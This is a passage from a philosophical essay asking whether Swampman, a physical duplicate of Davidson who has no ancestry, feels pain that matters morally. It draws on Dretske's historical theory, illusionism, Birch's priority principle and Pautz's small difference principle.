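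Kammerer also argues that it will often be indeterminate whether a creature is conscious. Our concept of consciousness refers to certain processes in human brains, and these have many properties. For instance, they might make information available throughout the brain and also take place in the prefrontal cortex. If an animal's brain does the first but has no cortex, there may be no fact about whether the animal is conscious. Kammerer thinks anything as morally important as we take consciousness to be would have to be clearly present or clearly absent in most cases.

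Birch (2022), on materialism and the moral status of animals, reaches a similar conclusion about indeterminacy but responds to it quite differently. He considers a popular kind of materialism, held by Papineau, on which we think about our experiences with special phenomenal concepts. He argues that if it is true, our concept of consciousness could refer equally well to a property of neurons found only in mammals or to a functional property that many more animals have.

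This matters for animals such as the octopus. Birch describes a 2021 experiment in which Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injection site, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid the one where they had received the acid. If nothing settles whether states like theirs are conscious, nothing settles how much an octopus's interests matter. Kammerer takes this sort of conclusion as a reason to doubt that consciousness is so important. Birch thinks it is important, and finds the conclusion deeply troubling.

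The case for consciousness is stronger for Swampman than for the octopus. He has both a mammal's neurons and the functional property, so he is conscious whichever of the two our concept of consciousness refers to. This is doubtful only if the concept could instead refer to a history of selection, which he lacks. It might, because the processes in our brains have such a history too. But someone who doubts for this reason that Swampman is in pain can't also be certain that he isn't.

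### If nobody has the real thing

Kammerer prefers a more radical view, strong illusionism, on which nobody is phenomenally conscious and it only seems to us that we are. On this view, we have what Keith Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal states, which are ordinary mental states that introspection misrepresents as having felt qualities. These differ from the states of Lee's quasi-conscious aliens, because Lee assumes that we are conscious and the aliens aren't.

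Illusionism has different moral consequences from the analogue reply, even though it may sound like the same reply applied to everyone. According to illusionism, even Davidson doesn't have what the analogue reply calls real pain, so an illusionist can't give him priority over Swampman on the grounds that only Davidson feels it. She also can't dismiss Swampman's burn on the grounds that he feels nothing, unless she is prepared to dismiss everyone's.

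If consciousness is what makes pain matter and illusionism is true, we have no reason to care about anyone's pain. Birch says ethics might then need significant revision. The obvious response is that quasi-phenomenal states matter in their own right. The pain of a burn holds your attention, makes you desperate for it to stop and spoils whatever else you are doing, and perhaps these effects are all that makes it bad.

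Someone who gives the analogue reply might borrow the illusionist's answer that pain is bad because of its role, since Swampman's state has the same effects on what he does. But an illusionist appeals to pain's role because she thinks there is no feeling that could make it bad. Someone who believes that Davidson does have feelings must explain why they don't matter. Kammerer also thinks that his arguments apply to quasi-phenomenal states. If he is right, these states could still have value, but they probably don't matter in any way that the states most similar to them don't.

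If illusionism and a historical theory of content are both true, a newly formed Swampman lacks the illusion of being conscious that other people have. An illusion is a misrepresentation, and on a historical theory he can't misrepresent anything. If burns matter because we take them to have felt qualities, his would not matter, again because he has no ancestors. An illusionist could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the historical theory of content, or by saying that burns matter because of what they do to us, however we represent them.

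### If the analogue matters less

Many people who accepted Dretske's theory would say that the neighbour should help Davidson first. Birch defends a principle that supports them. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, for example by feeling good or bad, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. He wants people with different moral theories to be able to accept this, so he leaves open whether the non-conscious being's interests count for nothing, always come second or just count for less. If they just count for less, the interests of enough burnt Swampmen could outweigh those of one burnt Davidson.

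Birch considers whether a state could matter morally just because it represents something as good or bad, even if it isn't conscious. He cites evidence that larger sums of money motivate people more than smaller ones, even when the amounts appear too briefly for them to notice. If so, the brain can assign value unconsciously. Some simple learning programs assign value too, and few people think we owe them anything. Birch concludes that we would still want to know whether anyone felt the state. Swampman's state is much more like pain than either of these, so the examples don't rule out that it matters morally, but they suggest that we care about more than whether a state represents something as bad.

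Birch doesn't explain why consciousness should make this difference, and allows that there may be no explanation. The lack of one is easy to accept when we think of pain simply as something that hurts, but much harder if hurting depends on the past in the way Dretske thinks. The principle would then give one of two physically identical men priority over the other because of their ancestry. If Swampman asked why his burn was given lower priority, it wouldn't be enough to answer that there was no deeper reason.

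The past often makes a moral difference between people, however alike they are. Davidson may owe the bank money and have promised to meet a friend for lunch, while Swampman has no debts or promises and no right to live in Davidson's house. So we can't object to Dretske by saying that physical duplicates must be morally alike in every way. But these differences come from what people have done and agreed to, which doesn't seem to affect how bad it is to be burned. Doctors sometimes ask about a patient's family because ancestry can leave traces in the body, but the difference in ancestry between Davidson and Swampman has left none.

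*The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (Pautz 2017) offers a "small difference principle" that makes this worry more precise. Roughly, if having some property gives you a reason for a certain attitude, then having a very similar property gives you a similar reason. If one pain is only slightly more intense than another, for example, it would be absurd to say you had a reason to want the first to stop but no reason to want the second to stop.

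The argument is about reasons for belief and uses pain only as a comparison. It is directed against theories like those of Dretske and Tye, on which being conscious of a colour consists in having a brain state that tracks it and is available for thought. Pautz imagines a planet where every black object has a red one sealed inside it, every grey object a reddish-orange one, and every white object a green one. The inner and outer colours are linked, so changing one changes the other. Mary, who lives there, has only ever seen black, grey and white, but her brain states track the inner colours as well as the outer ones, through almost identical relations.

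When Mary sees the outer colours, she has a reason to believe that black is more like grey than white. If tracking the inner colours gives her no reasons, a tiny difference between the two relations makes an enormous difference to what she has reason to believe. But if it does give her reasons, she has good reason to believe that red is more like orange than green, although she has never seen any of them. Pautz finds both results absurd and concludes that being conscious of a colour isn't a tracking relation.

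The argument also counts against Lee. Pautz points out that Lee compares only different creatures. We can easily accept that an alien has something as good as consciousness, because we have no idea what its life is like. It is much harder to believe that Mary, who has never seen red, has something as good as seeing it. Both philosophers agree that reductive materialism fits badly with the belief that consciousness is uniquely important. Lee concludes that we should doubt this belief if reductive materialism is true, while Pautz keeps the belief and rejects reductive materialism.

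Dretske has an answer if we apply Pautz's small difference principle to Swampman. On his theory, pain depends on a history of selection, and the difference between a very long history and none isn't small. The principle causes him more trouble when we apply it to the first animals with feelings. The last animals to feel nothing and the first to feel pain are only one generation of selection apart, so by the principle their injuries should matter almost equally.

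Pautz allows that small differences can add up, so Dretske could say that injuries matter a little more with each generation. But then an animal with a slightly longer line of suitable ancestors would have a slightly stronger claim to our help, even if its injuries affected it in the same way, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to defend that.

Pautz thinks that our relation to the things we are conscious of is unlike any other and has no physical definition. If so, it isn't arbitrary that this relation gives us reasons when mere tracking doesn't, just as it isn't arbitrary that severe pain matters and being a rock doesn't. This is a good explanation of how feeling could be so important. But people who deny that Swampman has feelings can't use it, because Pautz also thinks that what we are conscious of depends on the state of our brains, and Swampman's brain is in the same state as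 Davidson's.

### Being human and being hurt

The analogue reply compares having no experiences with not being human. Whether this helps with the moral question depends on whether being human matters in itself.

Many people think a functional analogue of experience doesn't matter morally. On some moral theories, only beings that can have conscious experiences have moral standing. Birch gives two examples, Peter Singer's hedonic utilitarianism and Tom Regan's theory of animal rights. On either theory, it matters if a dog burns its paw, even though a dog isn't human. So it doesn't matter that Swampman isn't human, but he has no moral standing if he has no experiences. Someone who holds such a theory can't infer from the irrelevance of his species that a lack of experiences would be harmless too. His species is irrelevant on these theories because moral standing depends on the ability to feel.

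Other people think being human does matter in itself, and gives even a patient who will never regain consciousness a claim that no dog has. On their view, Swampman lacks something important by not being human, so the comparison is no longer an example of a harmless lack. He would be worse off than either the patient or the dog, because he would be neither human nor able to feel.

Swampman might still have moral standing because of his plans. Birch discusses Chalmers's example of a "philosophical Vulcan", who is conscious but never feels good or bad about anything. It would be wrong to destroy a Vulcan for no reason, because he has goals that he thinks are worth pursuing. A newly formed Swampman has no goals if his states have no content, but Dretske believed that thoughts come from learning, so Swampman could acquire goals later. In ten years, he might really be writing a book about radical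 interpretation, and it would be wrong to burn the manuscript. The comparison isn't exact, because a Vulcan is conscious of whether his plans succeed and Swampman wouldn't be. Even if plans are enough for moral standing, they would give the neighbour a reason to save Swampman's writing hand so that he could finish the book, but not to bring him morphine.
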